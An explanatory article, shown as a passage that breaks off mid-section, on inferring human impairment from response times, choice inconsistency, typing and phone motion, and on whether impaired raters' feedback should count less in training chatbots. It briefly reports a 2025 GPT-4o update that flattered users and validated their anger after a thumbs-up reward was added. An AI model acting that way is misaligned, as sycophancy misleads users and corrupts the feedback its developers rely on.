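# Detecting human impairment from response times, inconsistent choices, typing and phone sensors

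## What impairment detection is and why it might be used to weigh feedback

Impairment detection means inferring from a person's behavior that they are thinking, reacting or moving worse than they normally do or once did. The impairment may pass within hours, as drunkenness does, or last, as dementia does. A police officer who asks a driver to walk a straight line is detecting impairment by eye. Researchers have tried to detect it from data that phones and computers collect in ordinary use. A measurable feature used to detect impairment, such as slow answers or uneven typing, is called a marker.

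Impairment detection might be used to weigh the human ratings that AI systems learn from. Suppose a person compares two chatbot answers at noon and prefers the one that advises against sending an angry letter to an employer. At 2 a.m., after several drinks, the same person sees the same two answers and prefers the one that helps write the letter. A company that trains its next model on both ratings would have to decide whether to count them equally.

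People do use chatbots late at night. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, classified 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and found that religion and philosophy rose in the ranking of topics from the middle of the night until dawn. They did not record whether users were sober or rested, so their data cannot show how much late-night feedback comes from impaired people.

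### How ratings become a training signal

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

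P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher, and to 88% if it scores two points higher. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. This means you can't tell from comparisons alone how good an answer is in absolute terms.

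Developers fit the model by finding the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, they maximise the average logarithm of those probabilities, giving every comparison the same weight. To discount a doubtful comparison, they would multiply its term in the average by a number below one, or by zero to drop it.

Some of the feedback comes from ordinary users, and the weight it gets can change how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.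 User feedback can favour such answers even when the users are not impaired.

The Bradley–Terry formula already leaves room for error, since it gives the lower-scoring answer some chance of winning. But it treats such choices as luck. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, add the rater's state to the formula, so that the same answer can have one score for a person in one state and a different score for that person in another. If the deviations are independent and centred on a stable preference, they average out as ratings accumulate. A shift in one direction does not. Suppose 20% of ratings come from people in an altered state, and the state raises the chance of choosing answer A by 15 percentage points. The pooled chance then rises by 3 points, and a million more ratings gathered in the same way would leave it there. (Random clicking is milder: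 it pulls every choice towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between scores without reversing them.)

Those figures are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider distressed annotators rather than drunk ones, and they propose a hypothesis and a plan to test it. They report no direct evidence that the state of people who rate AI answers has affected any model.

### Why learning preferences needs a model of mistakes

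*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that treats behaviour as preference plus random slips may predict the next cigarette very well but wrongly conclude that the person values smoking, because this person always slips in the same direction.

Their alternative includes hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue rewards that are available soon. Someone with this tendency takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In one of their examples, a simulated agent eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. On the cafe trip it takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop, which makes sense for someone who expects to give in to temptation. A model that allowed for temptation assigned a 59% probability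 to the agent preferring the cafe. A model without it inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the cafe trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% (plus or minus 7 points) thought the agent preferred the cafe, which is close to an even split. So the most frequent choice is not necessarily the preferred one, but they did not clearly agree on which choices were lapses.

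More data would not be enough to show which of the rater's choices was the mistake. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. He argues that working out what the human wants would still be an unsolved problem. Accurate prediction only allows the AI to imitate the human, errors included. To do better, the AI needs an account of which parts of the behaviour to disregard, which is why Christiano writes that "the error model isn't an afterthought". A perfect predictor of the rater in the opening example would forecast the noon choice at noon and the 2 a.m. choice at 2 a.m., but neither forecast would identify the mistake. Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one point to another.

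Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observing a person's actions is not enough to determine what the person wants. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases. For any pattern of actions and any reward function, some planner would produce those actions from that reward function. The same actions could therefore come from a person who is pursuing a goal competently, pursuing the opposite goal and getting everything backwards, or wanting nothing and acting by rote.

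Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, and most of the paper is about why. If both the wants and the planner in a sensible account of a person are reversed, the two reversals cancel. The predicted actions stay the same, and the new account is almost exactly as simple as the old one. Accounts in which the person wants nothing, or wants to do exactly what they do, are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about what people want or what counts as reasoning well that no amount of observation can supply.

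"People judge worse when drunk" is a widely shared assumption of this type. Impairment detection is appealing for preference learning because it provides a reason to distrust some choices that does not depend on the choices themselves. The theorem still applies, though, because typing speed is also behaviour, and someone has to assume that erratic typing goes with bad judgment rather than with, say, candour.

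### The chain from behaviour to weight

The argument for discounting the 2 a.m. rating therefore depends on three claims: that the person's behaviour indicates a state such as drunkenness, that this state worsens their judgment of the question at hand, and that worse judgment justifies giving the rating less weight. Any one of these claims can be false even if the other two are true.

Behaviour that looks like impairment may have another cause. People also type slowly with cold hands, on a new phone or while holding a baby. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), a study of people labelling the sentiment of texts, inferred fatigue from the labels without measuring it separately. Its three annotators gave longer runs of identical labels as the work went on, from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in a row at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches.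 The trend was clear for two of the three, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply in those last batches. Either fatigue or boredom could explain these changes.

Even a real impairment may leave the relevant judgment intact. Someone who brakes late after a sleepless night may still know which of two summaries is clearer. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes choosing annotators by their mood and fatigue, and its simulated annotators lose a fixed amount of performance at each fatigue threshold, 2% in one example. The simulation assumes that fatigue harms judgment, so it cannot test whether it does. People's answers can also change without getting worse. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of a person who likes apples on weekdays and oranges at weekends, and argues for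 assessing preferences over time rather than at a single moment.

Whether worse judgment deserves less weight is an ethical question, and many find John Rawls's answer natural. He held that moral theory should start from "considered judgments", those a person makes with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls would discard judgments made with hesitation or little confidence. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* adds that judgments are more likely to be distorted when people are "upset, frightened, tired or intoxicated". Philosophers disagree about this filter. Rawls also meant it for readers examining their own convictions, which is different from a company filtering its customers' opinions. A person who was frightened at 2 a.m. is still the best available witness to whether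 an answer calmed them.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators can also change which prompts are classified as harmful, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). In a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. Without evidence that it does, discounting inconsistent annotators amounts to choosing a stricter standard of harm.

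English law distinguishes having an impairment from being unable to make a decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make a particular decision at the relevant time. No one may establish incapacity merely by pointing to a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. The Act's explanatory notes say that a person may lack capacity for one matter but not another, and that the loss may be temporary or fluctuate. Coventry City Council's guidance on the Act lists the effects of drugs and alcohol among the possible causes. The Act governs decisions with far higher stakes than rating a chatbot, but an AI developer who gives people's feedback less weight just because they type slowly skips steps required to establish incapacity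 under the Act.

### Signals and comparisons

Four kinds of signal recur in the research. Response time, also called latency, is the time between a prompt and the person's answer. It lengthens with tiredness and alcohol, but also when two options are hard to tell apart, and a quick answer can be a sign of strong preference. Answers are inconsistent when a person rates the same thing differently on two occasions or makes choices that break transitivity (preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A). Keystroke dynamics are the timing of key presses and releases, regardless of the words typed. Phone motion is measured by sensors such as the accelerometer, which registers how the phone speeds up, slows down and tilts as its owner walks or holds it.

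Inconsistency looks like the most relevant of these because it concerns the judgments themselves. It is also very common. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 on more than half of the near-identical pairs he or she rated. One person scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The study did not measure impairment, but it seems unlikely that half of these annotators were impaired.

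All four signals have to be compared with either the person's own normal behaviour or other people's. A record of the person's normal behaviour, called a personal baseline, accounts for habits such as always typing slowly. But it takes time to collect, and it misleads if the person was already impaired during collection. Comparison with other people can be used immediately, but it tends to flag anyone who is habitually slow, including older people, people with motor disabilities and people writing in a second language.

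The best comparison depends on how long the impairment lasts. People return to normal after drunkenness or sleep loss, so their behavior can be compared with their own baseline, and a developer could ask the question again the next day. Mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline short of dementia, may develop over years. If the baseline keeps updating, it will shift along with the decline, and the person's behavior will not look unusual.

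Lasting impairment also weakens the case for discounting. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper on people whose preferences may change before they act, suggests judging their welfare by their earlier preferences if the change comes from temptation, and by their later ones if it comes from altered circumstances such as illness or parenthood. By that reasoning, the noon rating should count for more than the drunken one, but someone who has become ill should be judged by their current preferences. Dementia doesn't fit neatly into either case, because it can change what someone needs and also damage their ability to judge it, and there would be no natural point at which to stop discounting that person's ratings.

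### How researchers measure accuracy

Most detectors produce a score, and their designers choose a threshold above which the detector flags a person as impaired. Sensitivity is the share of impaired people it flags, and specificity is the share of unimpaired people it does not flag. Lowering the threshold flags more impaired people but also more unimpaired people, so either figure means little on its own.

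Many studies instead report a single number, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen impaired case than to a randomly chosen unimpaired one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so two detectors with the same AUC can perform quite differently at the threshold someone uses.

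The chance that a flagged person is impaired is called the positive predictive value. None of these measures gives it, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are impaired. When impairment is rare, most flags can be false even if sensitivity and specificity are both high. A study that recruits equal numbers of drunk and sober volunteers has a base rate of one half, far above what a chatbot company should expect among its users on a weekday afternoon.

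Studies also differ in how they determine who is truly impaired. They may use a breath alcohol reading, the number of hours awake, a doctor's diagnosis or the person's own report of how much they drank. Each of these establishes only the person's state, so a detector can match any of them perfectly without anyone having checked whether the people it flags choose worse answers.

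## Laboratory alcohol studies: movement, reaction and phone tasks

Impairment from alcohol is the easiest kind to study in a laboratory, because experimenters can choose the dose and check it with a breath test. In a typical experiment, volunteers do a task sober, drink a measured amount of alcohol and repeat the task at intervals while experimenters track their blood or breath alcohol concentration. Most US states set the legal limit for driving at 0.08%, which is 0.8 grams of alcohol per litre of blood.

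To work out how much each person should drink, experimenters commonly use the Widmark formula. One version is:

dose in grams = W × r × (C + b × t)

W is body weight in kilograms, and r reflects how widely alcohol spreads through the body (about 0.7 litres per kilogram for men and slightly less for women). C is the target concentration in grams per litre, b is the amount the body eliminates each hour (about 0.15 grams per litre), and t is the number of hours since the dose. To reach 0.10% after an hour, a 70 kg man needs about 57 grams of alcohol, roughly four US standard drinks. People absorb and eliminate alcohol at different rates, so the formula is only a starting point, and the breath tests measure the level each person reached.

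Testing the same person sober and drunk keeps differences in people's natural coordination from affecting the comparison. If performance worsens as the dose rises, and a control group that drank no alcohol doesn't worsen over the same hours, alcohol is very probably the cause. Without a control group, the comparison can be distorted because people improve at a task with practice and get worse as they tire during the day.

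Laboratory alcohol studies provide much less evidence about people unlike their volunteers. To keep volunteers safe, experimenters recruit healthy, mostly young people and exclude anyone with a relevant illness or a drinking problem. Volunteers usually arrive rested and work in a quiet room. A detector's specificity could be far lower among people who are older, ill, or watching television while they type.

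### Which abilities alcohol affects

Dry, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *Dose-related effects of alcohol on cognitive functioning*, looked for a single test that could serve as a marker of intoxication. They randomly assigned 56 adults to drink vodka in orange juice or plain orange juice, and tested them on six tasks as the alcohol group's level rose towards 0.10% in three steps. Everyone had practised the tasks four times beforehand. The researchers thought it impractical to fool experienced drinkers at such doses, so participants knew which group they were in. Expecting to do badly may therefore account for some of the difference between the groups.

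The table gives the gap between the groups in standard deviations, with higher numbers meaning a larger impairment.

| Task | 0.048% | 0.082% | 0.10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory (pointing to each design once) | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Inspection time | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Holding back a response to a rare target | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Divided visual attention | 0.36 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Trail-making, part B (mental flexibility) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
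| Planning a short route through 70 points | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Only inspection time met the study's criteria for a marker. It is the shortest time an image must stay on screen for a person to make a simple two-way judgment about it. The working-memory task showed larger effects and a clearer response to dose, but it was ruled out because it took 10 to 15 minutes, compared with about five for inspection time. The inspection-time effect was no larger at 0.082% than at 0.048%.

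Inspection time also differs from response time because it measures how briefly the image appeared, and participants can take as long as they like to answer. A chatbot company couldn't measure it by logging how quickly people reply, and would have to interrupt them with a test. Even then, the groups' scores would overlap a good deal. If scores are normally distributed, a gap of 0.83 standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of about 0.72.

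Route planning did not decline significantly at any dose, but with 28 people in each group, Dry and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect. Their results still show that alcohol impairs some abilities more than others, so a poor score on one task is weak evidence about performance on another.

### Walking with a phone

Drunk people sway and phones contain accelerometers, so researchers have often tried to detect drunkenness from walking. In *A Preliminary Study Using Smartphone Accelerometers to Sense Gait Impairments*, Suffoletto, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) gave 22 adults an hour to drink enough vodka to reach an alcohol concentration of 0.20%. That is about a third of a litre for a man of 76 kg, the average weight in the study. Before the participants drank, and then every hour for up to seven hours, an experimenter strapped a phone to each participant's lower back with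 an elastic belt, and the participant walked ten steps, turned round and walked ten steps back.

The analysis covers the 17 people who completed at least one walk above 0.08%. The researchers cut each walk into one-second windows and computed features such as the average and variability of side-to-side acceleration. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of one of two outcomes, to classify each window as above or below 0.08%. Mean accuracy was 92.5%, with a sensitivity of 0.89, a specificity of 0.92 and a positive predictive value of 0.77.

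A naive model that ignored how people walked was right 88.2% of the time, because participants were over the limit on most of their walks and "drunk" was usually the correct guess. Using the walking data cut the error rate from about 12% to 7.5%, a real improvement but a much smaller one than "92.5% accurate" suggests. It is not clear how the researchers arrived at 88.2%. In their published counts for the return walk, 761 of 971 windows were above the limit, so always guessing "drunk" would have been right for 78% of them. The true gain may therefore be larger.

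In the other figures, "sensitivity" probably refers to sober windows rather than drunk ones. One participant had 9 windows below the limit and 49 above it, and the model's reported sensitivity for this person was 0.50, with an accuracy of 0.91. Those results fit a test set of about 11 windows, two of them sober, in which the model got one sober window wrong. If sensitivity referred to drunk windows, the model would have missed half of them, and its accuracy would have been much lower. Most of the other participants' results fit the same reading. If this reading is right, the model correctly identified 92% of drunk windows and 89% of sober ones, and the 0.77 is the chance that a window labelled sober really was. Those rates are respectable, but if only one window in twenty were drunk, about 31% of the model's "drunk" labels would be correct.

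Suffoletto and colleagues first tried a single model for everyone, testing it on each person in turn after training it on the others. It performed poorly, which they attribute to differences in how people walk. One person's ordinary sway may look like another's after several drinks, so a model needs a personal baseline of sober walks. Their individual models also needed drunk examples. A phone company could collect sober walks fairly easily, but to collect drunk ones it would need each customer to agree to get drunk and take breathalyser tests.

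### The problem of overlapping windows

A fair test of a detector uses data that were not used to train it. Suffoletto and colleagues divided the movement data into one-second windows, each overlapping the next by half a second. They put 80% of each person's data into a training set and 20% into a test set, and do not mention keeping all the windows from a walk in the same set. If software assigned the windows at random, as is usual, many test windows would have contained movement that was also in the training set.

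Their published counts suggest a worse problem. Fourteen of the 17 participants had between 7 and 11 windows below the limit, about as many as a single ten-step walk yields. For these people, the sober examples in both sets must have come largely from the same few seconds of walking, so the model could have succeeded by recognising that particular walk. Because the experimenters took the phone off and strapped it back on between trials, a slight change in the belt's angle might have been enough to identify the walk. There is no evidence that this happened, but the design leaves it possible. A fairer test would train on some sober and drunk walks and test on others, preferably recorded on another day.

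Later work has dealt with part of this problem. In *DUI Detection From Gait Using a Multichannel 1DCNN-Attention-BiLSTM Framework*, Uche, Agu and colleagues (2025) used data from 121 people who drank alcohol and walked along a hospital corridor with a phone at the waist. They describe dividing the data by participant before cutting it into overlapping windows, which keeps fragments of one walk from appearing in both the training and test sets. Their neural network reached 93% accuracy. About 14 million of their 18 million sensor readings were sober, so always answering "sober" would score about 78%. The network's gain over that baseline is considerably larger than in the 2020 study.

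This is the best evidence so far that a model can recognise drunken walking in people it was not trained on. The model still needs some data from each person, because the researchers rescaled everyone's readings by their own average and spread. They have not yet tested it on people who walk unsteadily for other reasons, who are the most likely to be wrongly flagged as drunk.

The same research group has also tried to distinguish alcohol from marijuana impairment by gait. Li, Uche and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminating Between Marijuana and Alcohol Gait Impairments Using Tile CNN*, report 94.6% accuracy, but they had 101 participants who drank alcohol and only 10 who smoked marijuana. If each person contributed the same amount of data, guessing "alcohol" every time would be right 91% of the time. Their AUC of 0.94 is more encouraging, but ten marijuana smokers are too few to give much confidence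 in it, and the two groups came from separate studies.

Instead of giving people alcohol, some researchers have them wear goggles that distort vision. Qi, Uche and Agu (2025), in *Comprehensive Performance Comparison of Signal Processing Features in Machine Learning Classification*, classified five simulated levels of intoxication with 84.9% accuracy in 15 people, without splitting any person's data between the training and test sets. Marciniak and Zubert (2026), in *Recognition of Gait Alterations Induced by Alcohol-Impairment Simulation Goggles*, found that walks recorded outdoors were easier to classify than walks recorded in their first set-up, which was indoors. Goggles make people walk oddly without slowing their thinking, so these studies show that phones can detect an odd walk, but not that they can detect alcohol.

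A detector that runs continuously can also raise a false alarm at each new reading, and successive readings resemble one another. *In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control* (2026) addresses this with a system that uses sensors on an electric scooter and sounds an alarm only when enough evidence has built up. With false alarms limited to 2.3%, the system caught 91% of rides at the higher of two alcohol levels, typically within 25 seconds, but only 50% at the lower level. Methods that ignored the resemblance between successive readings exceeded this limit. It would be easy to make the same mistake with chatbot users, whose messages in one evening are not independent evidence about their state.

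### Reaction tests and everyday phone tasks

People rating chatbot answers are usually sitting still, so what they do on the screen matters more than how they walk. In *Drunk User Interfaces* (2018), Mariakakis, Parsi and colleagues built an app with five short tasks: typing a phrase, tracing an unlock pattern, holding the phone level while its camera measured heart rate, reacting to a square that changed colour, and reacting to whichever of four squares changed. Fourteen people attended five sessions at about the same time of day and stayed sober for the first. In each of the other four, they did the tasks sober and again after drinking to a target blood alcohol level, which rose from 0.02% to 0.08% over the week.

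The app estimated alcohol level with an average error of 0.005 percentage points, about the accuracy claimed for the breathalyser. This required correcting for practice, so the researchers fitted a learning curve to each person's sober results and compared the drunken results with it. When they used only each person's first sober session as the baseline, the average error tripled to 0.015 points. With that baseline and a dividing line of 0.04%, sensitivity was 81.8% and specificity 61.8%, so the app wrongly flagged more than a third of the people at or below 0.04%. Always guessing 0.05% would give an average error of 0.02 points across the four targets.

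The better figure may partly reflect practice rather than alcohol. For safety, everyone received the doses in the same rising order, so the alcohol level rose with the number of times people had used the app. If the learning curves didn't fully remove the effect of practice, the model could have used what remained to infer the session, and with it the dose. Testing on people left out of training doesn't rule this out, because they followed the same schedule.

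The results also depend heavily on one task. Estimates from the four-square task alone correlated at 0.97 with the breathalyser, compared with 0.65 for the very similar one-square task, and combining the two gave 0.68. Because adding the second task's data made the estimates so much worse, the method needs to be tested again on new people before anyone relies on it. Mariakakis and colleagues had no placebo group, and they accept that sleepiness can look much like drunkenness.

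*S-ADL* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), short for smartphone-based activities of daily living, replaced such tests with everyday phone tasks. Forty students aged 20 to 32, all using the same model of phone, did tasks such as saving a contact, replying to a text message to arrange a meeting, transferring money and looking up the weather. They did this three times sober, three times at 0.03–0.04% and three times at 0.07–0.08%. The best model separated the highest level from the other two with 81% accuracy and an AUC of 0.78 in people left out of training. Always guessing "lower" would score 67%, because two-thirds of the sessions were at the two lower levels. The best model for distinguishing all three levels was 64% accurate, compared with 33% by chance.

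This model had no sober baseline for the people it was tested on, so its result is more useful to a company with new users than a higher figure that depends on a week of calibration. But the students followed a script, so they all had the same message to answer, and a long pause may well be a sign of alcohol in that setting. Pauses are harder to interpret in chatbot users because they face different questions.

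Typing was among the most informative signals. In the model that separated the highest level from the rest, the most important measure was the typical time between characters (a form of flight time) while people searched for information. Slow texting and slow banking also helped. In *Drunk User Interfaces*, however, where people copied a set phrase, typing had a correlation of only 0.68 with breathalyser readings, even after allowing for practice. Lee and colleagues suggest that composing a reply is more revealing because it takes thought as well as finger control. That is plausible, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to test it.

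Mariakakis and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had measured alcohol's effect on touchscreen typing, and there still seem to be no good experiments devoted to typing under alcohol. Outside the laboratory, *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, a 2026 review, cites a study that linked heavy drinking to how often people pressed keys. Neither that link nor the phone tasks show how much a given dose would change someone's hold or flight times.

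Lee and colleagues also scored whether the students did each errand correctly. Leaving those scores out lowered the model's accuracy only slightly, from 81.4% to 80.8%, so the model could flag a student who did every errand correctly but slowly.

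## Experiments on whether impaired people choose inconsistently

Slow people can be competent, so a developer might prefer to look at the choices themselves. If people contradict themselves more when drunk or exhausted than when sober and rested, contradictory feedback would be a sign of impairment. Economists and psychologists have tested this, mostly with gambles for small sums of money, and have generally found that drunk or sleepy people choose about as consistently as anyone else, although some of them choose different things.

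### Transitivity, GARP and the efficiency index

The simplest test of consistency is whether a person's preferences are transitive. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates transitivity, and this pattern is called a cycle. Any model that gives each option a single fixed score, such as the Bradley–Terry formula, assumes transitivity, because if A scores above B and B scores above C, A must score above C.

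Purchases need a different test because shoppers choose from everything they can afford rather than from pairs. If a person buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, economists infer that the person prefers the first bundle. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of such purchases implies that a person prefers bundle X to bundle Y, the person never buys Y when X would have cost less.

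Suppose someone buys coffee and beer on two occasions:

| Prices | Bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee $1, beer $2 | 2 coffees, 4 beers | $10 | $8 |
| Coffee $2, beer $1 | 4 coffees, 2 beers | $10 | $8 |

Each time, the person could have had the other bundle and kept $2. The first purchase implies a preference for the bundle with more beer and the second implies the opposite, so together they violate GARP. By a theorem of the economist Sydney Afriat, a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some fixed utility function could explain them all. (A utility function gives each bundle a score, which here must rise with the quantity of each good.)

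Violations vary in severity, so researchers usually report the critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, they treat a purchase as preferred to another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than a certain fraction of what the person spent. The index is the largest fraction at which no contradiction remains, so a perfectly consistent buyer scores 1. In the example, the other bundle would have cost 80% of the money spent both times, so the index is 0.8.

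The efficiency index depends on the worst contradiction. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes several alternatives, including the Houtman–Maks index, the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with one another. In the example, that share is one half. If the same person made 48 more purchases that were all consistent with the first one, the share would rise to 0.98, but the efficiency index would still be no higher than 0.8. A single mistaken click can therefore make a careful person look quite inconsistent on the efficiency index.

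Passing these tests doesn't require much intelligence. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* shows that a worm with about 300 neurons chooses its food as if it were maximising utility, so a person could plausibly do the same after four drinks.

### Telling cycles from noise

People who have a perfectly stable ranking will still produce cycles if they sometimes answer carelessly. Suppose a person ranks A above B above C but gives the wrong answer to each comparison with probability e, independently of the others. A cycle appears if only the comparison of A with C goes wrong, or if the other two both go wrong and that one goes right. The total probability is:

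e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

An error rate of 10% produces cycles in 9% of triples, and a rate of 20% produces them in 16%. Even someone who answered every question by coin flip would produce cycles in only 25% of triples.

This makes cycles an inefficient way to detect impairment, because few people rate enough chatbot answers in an evening. If a developer knows that a person normally errs 10% of the time, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 120 independent triples, or some 360 comparisons, for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the change. If the developer also had to estimate the normal rate from the person's earlier answers, they would need about 275 triples in each state.

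Asking the same question twice is more efficient. If e is the error rate, the two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18% at the lower error rate (10%) and 32% at the higher one (20%). About 54 repeated questions would be enough to tell the two error rates apart if people did not remember their first answers.

Neither method shows why the error rate has risen. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person picks the lower-scoring answer 10% of the time if the scores differ by 2.2 points, and 20% of the time if they differ by 1.4. A sober person given more closely matched pairs would therefore look the same as someone whose judgment had become noisier.

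Cycles can also come from a person who makes no errors. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who repeatedly offers an adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. The adviser picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices form a cycle when pooled across days, although her ranking on any given day is transitive. She picks the place nearer to wherever she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days.

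Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings. If P(AB) is the probability of choosing A over B, such a mixture must satisfy the following condition for every three options:

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which just passes. A second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices give 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which fails, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them. The second adviser fails despite looking more rational than the first, because the majority choices form a consistent ranking of A, then B, then C.

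When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 earlier data sets, only four violated the condition significantly, about as many as one would expect by chance. The team also reanalysed the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 demonstration of intransitive choice. Tversky had selected eight of 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles, and only one of the eight violated the condition significantly.

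They then ran their own version with 18 students, who each made 818 choices between gambles. The students compared every pair from each of three sets of five gambles 20 times. One student violated the condition significantly, in two of the three sets. Simulations suggested the test would detect a violation about 77% of the time, so a weak test alone is unlikely to explain why so few violations were found.

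The number of cycles was a poor indicator of which students had violated the condition. The two sets of choices that violated it significantly had 29 and 46 cycles out of a possible 100, but a dozen other sets had more than 29 and were statistically compatible with transitive preferences. One student produced 55 cycles, slightly more than the 50 that coin flipping would give on average. The gambles in that set all had the same expected value, so the student may have found them about equally attractive. A detector that counted cycles would have flagged this student, who had no known impairment.

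Researchers still disagree about how to identify genuine intransitivity. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, note that experiments regularly find violations of transitivity, and look for ways to identify those that reflect people's actual preferences. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts the method of Regenwetter and colleagues, which assumes that a person draws a new ranking for each choice, with one that treats randomness in choices differently. That assumption would suit drunkenness poorly, because someone who is drunk for one choice is usually still drunk for the next.

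### Alcohol and consistency

In the laboratory study *Is Cognitive Impairment Related to Violations of Rationality?*, Davis-Stober and colleagues had the same people choose between lotteries both sober and intoxicated with alcohol. Their analysis distinguished people who have a stable ranking of the lotteries but make errors in choosing from people who choose without error but whose ranking varies. Alcohol had no major effect on whether people violated transitivity. For a minority, it changed how they perceived or chose between lotteries with similar features, which could alter their ranking.

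Of the alcohol experiments, this one is the most relevant to whether contradictions could reveal drunkenness, because it compares people with themselves and allows for noise. The minority also matters, since two answers from the same chatbot are often similar. But a developer would have to identify the users in that minority, and the cycle calculation shows how many answers that could take.

In a related experiment on decisions about sex, *Acute alcohol effects on risky sexual decision making*, Hatz, McCarthy and Davis-Stober (2020) found that nearly all participants let an option's good features make up for its bad ones. They did so whichever drink they had been given, and whether their alcohol level was rising or falling.

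Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013), in *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar*, ran experiments at a bar where patrons drank of their own accord, and compared the patrons' choices with their blood alcohol concentrations. Patrons well above the legal driving limit satisfied GARP and the independence axiom about as often as sober ones. The independence axiom requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it after both are mixed with the same third lottery.

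Testing people in a bar makes the result more realistic but harder to interpret, because the patrons decided how much to drink. If people who drink heavily in bars are unusually consistent when sober, alcohol could have reduced their consistency without making them less consistent than everyone else. The laboratory study of lotteries doesn't have this problem and found a similar result, which makes that explanation less likely.

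### Alcohol and the content of choices

Burghart and colleagues also tested willingness to take risks at the bar. Men's choices did not vary with their alcohol level. Women with low levels were more cautious than men, but women with higher levels accepted more risk than those with low levels, and the researchers estimated that the difference between men and women would vanish at nearly twice the legal limit. If alcohol caused this pattern, it changed how much risk women accepted without making their choices less consistent.

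The direction of the change is far from settled. Corazzini, Filippin and Vanin (2015), in *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol*, cite another field study in which women became more cautious as their alcohol level rose. Their own experiment, at the University of Milan, had three groups. One group never heard alcohol mentioned. Participants in the other two knew that their peach juice might contain alcohol, and were randomly assigned either a dose intended to bring their alcohol level to about 0.08% or juice with a little grappa around the rim of the glass. Both of these groups first sucked a strong lozenge to make the alcohol harder to taste.

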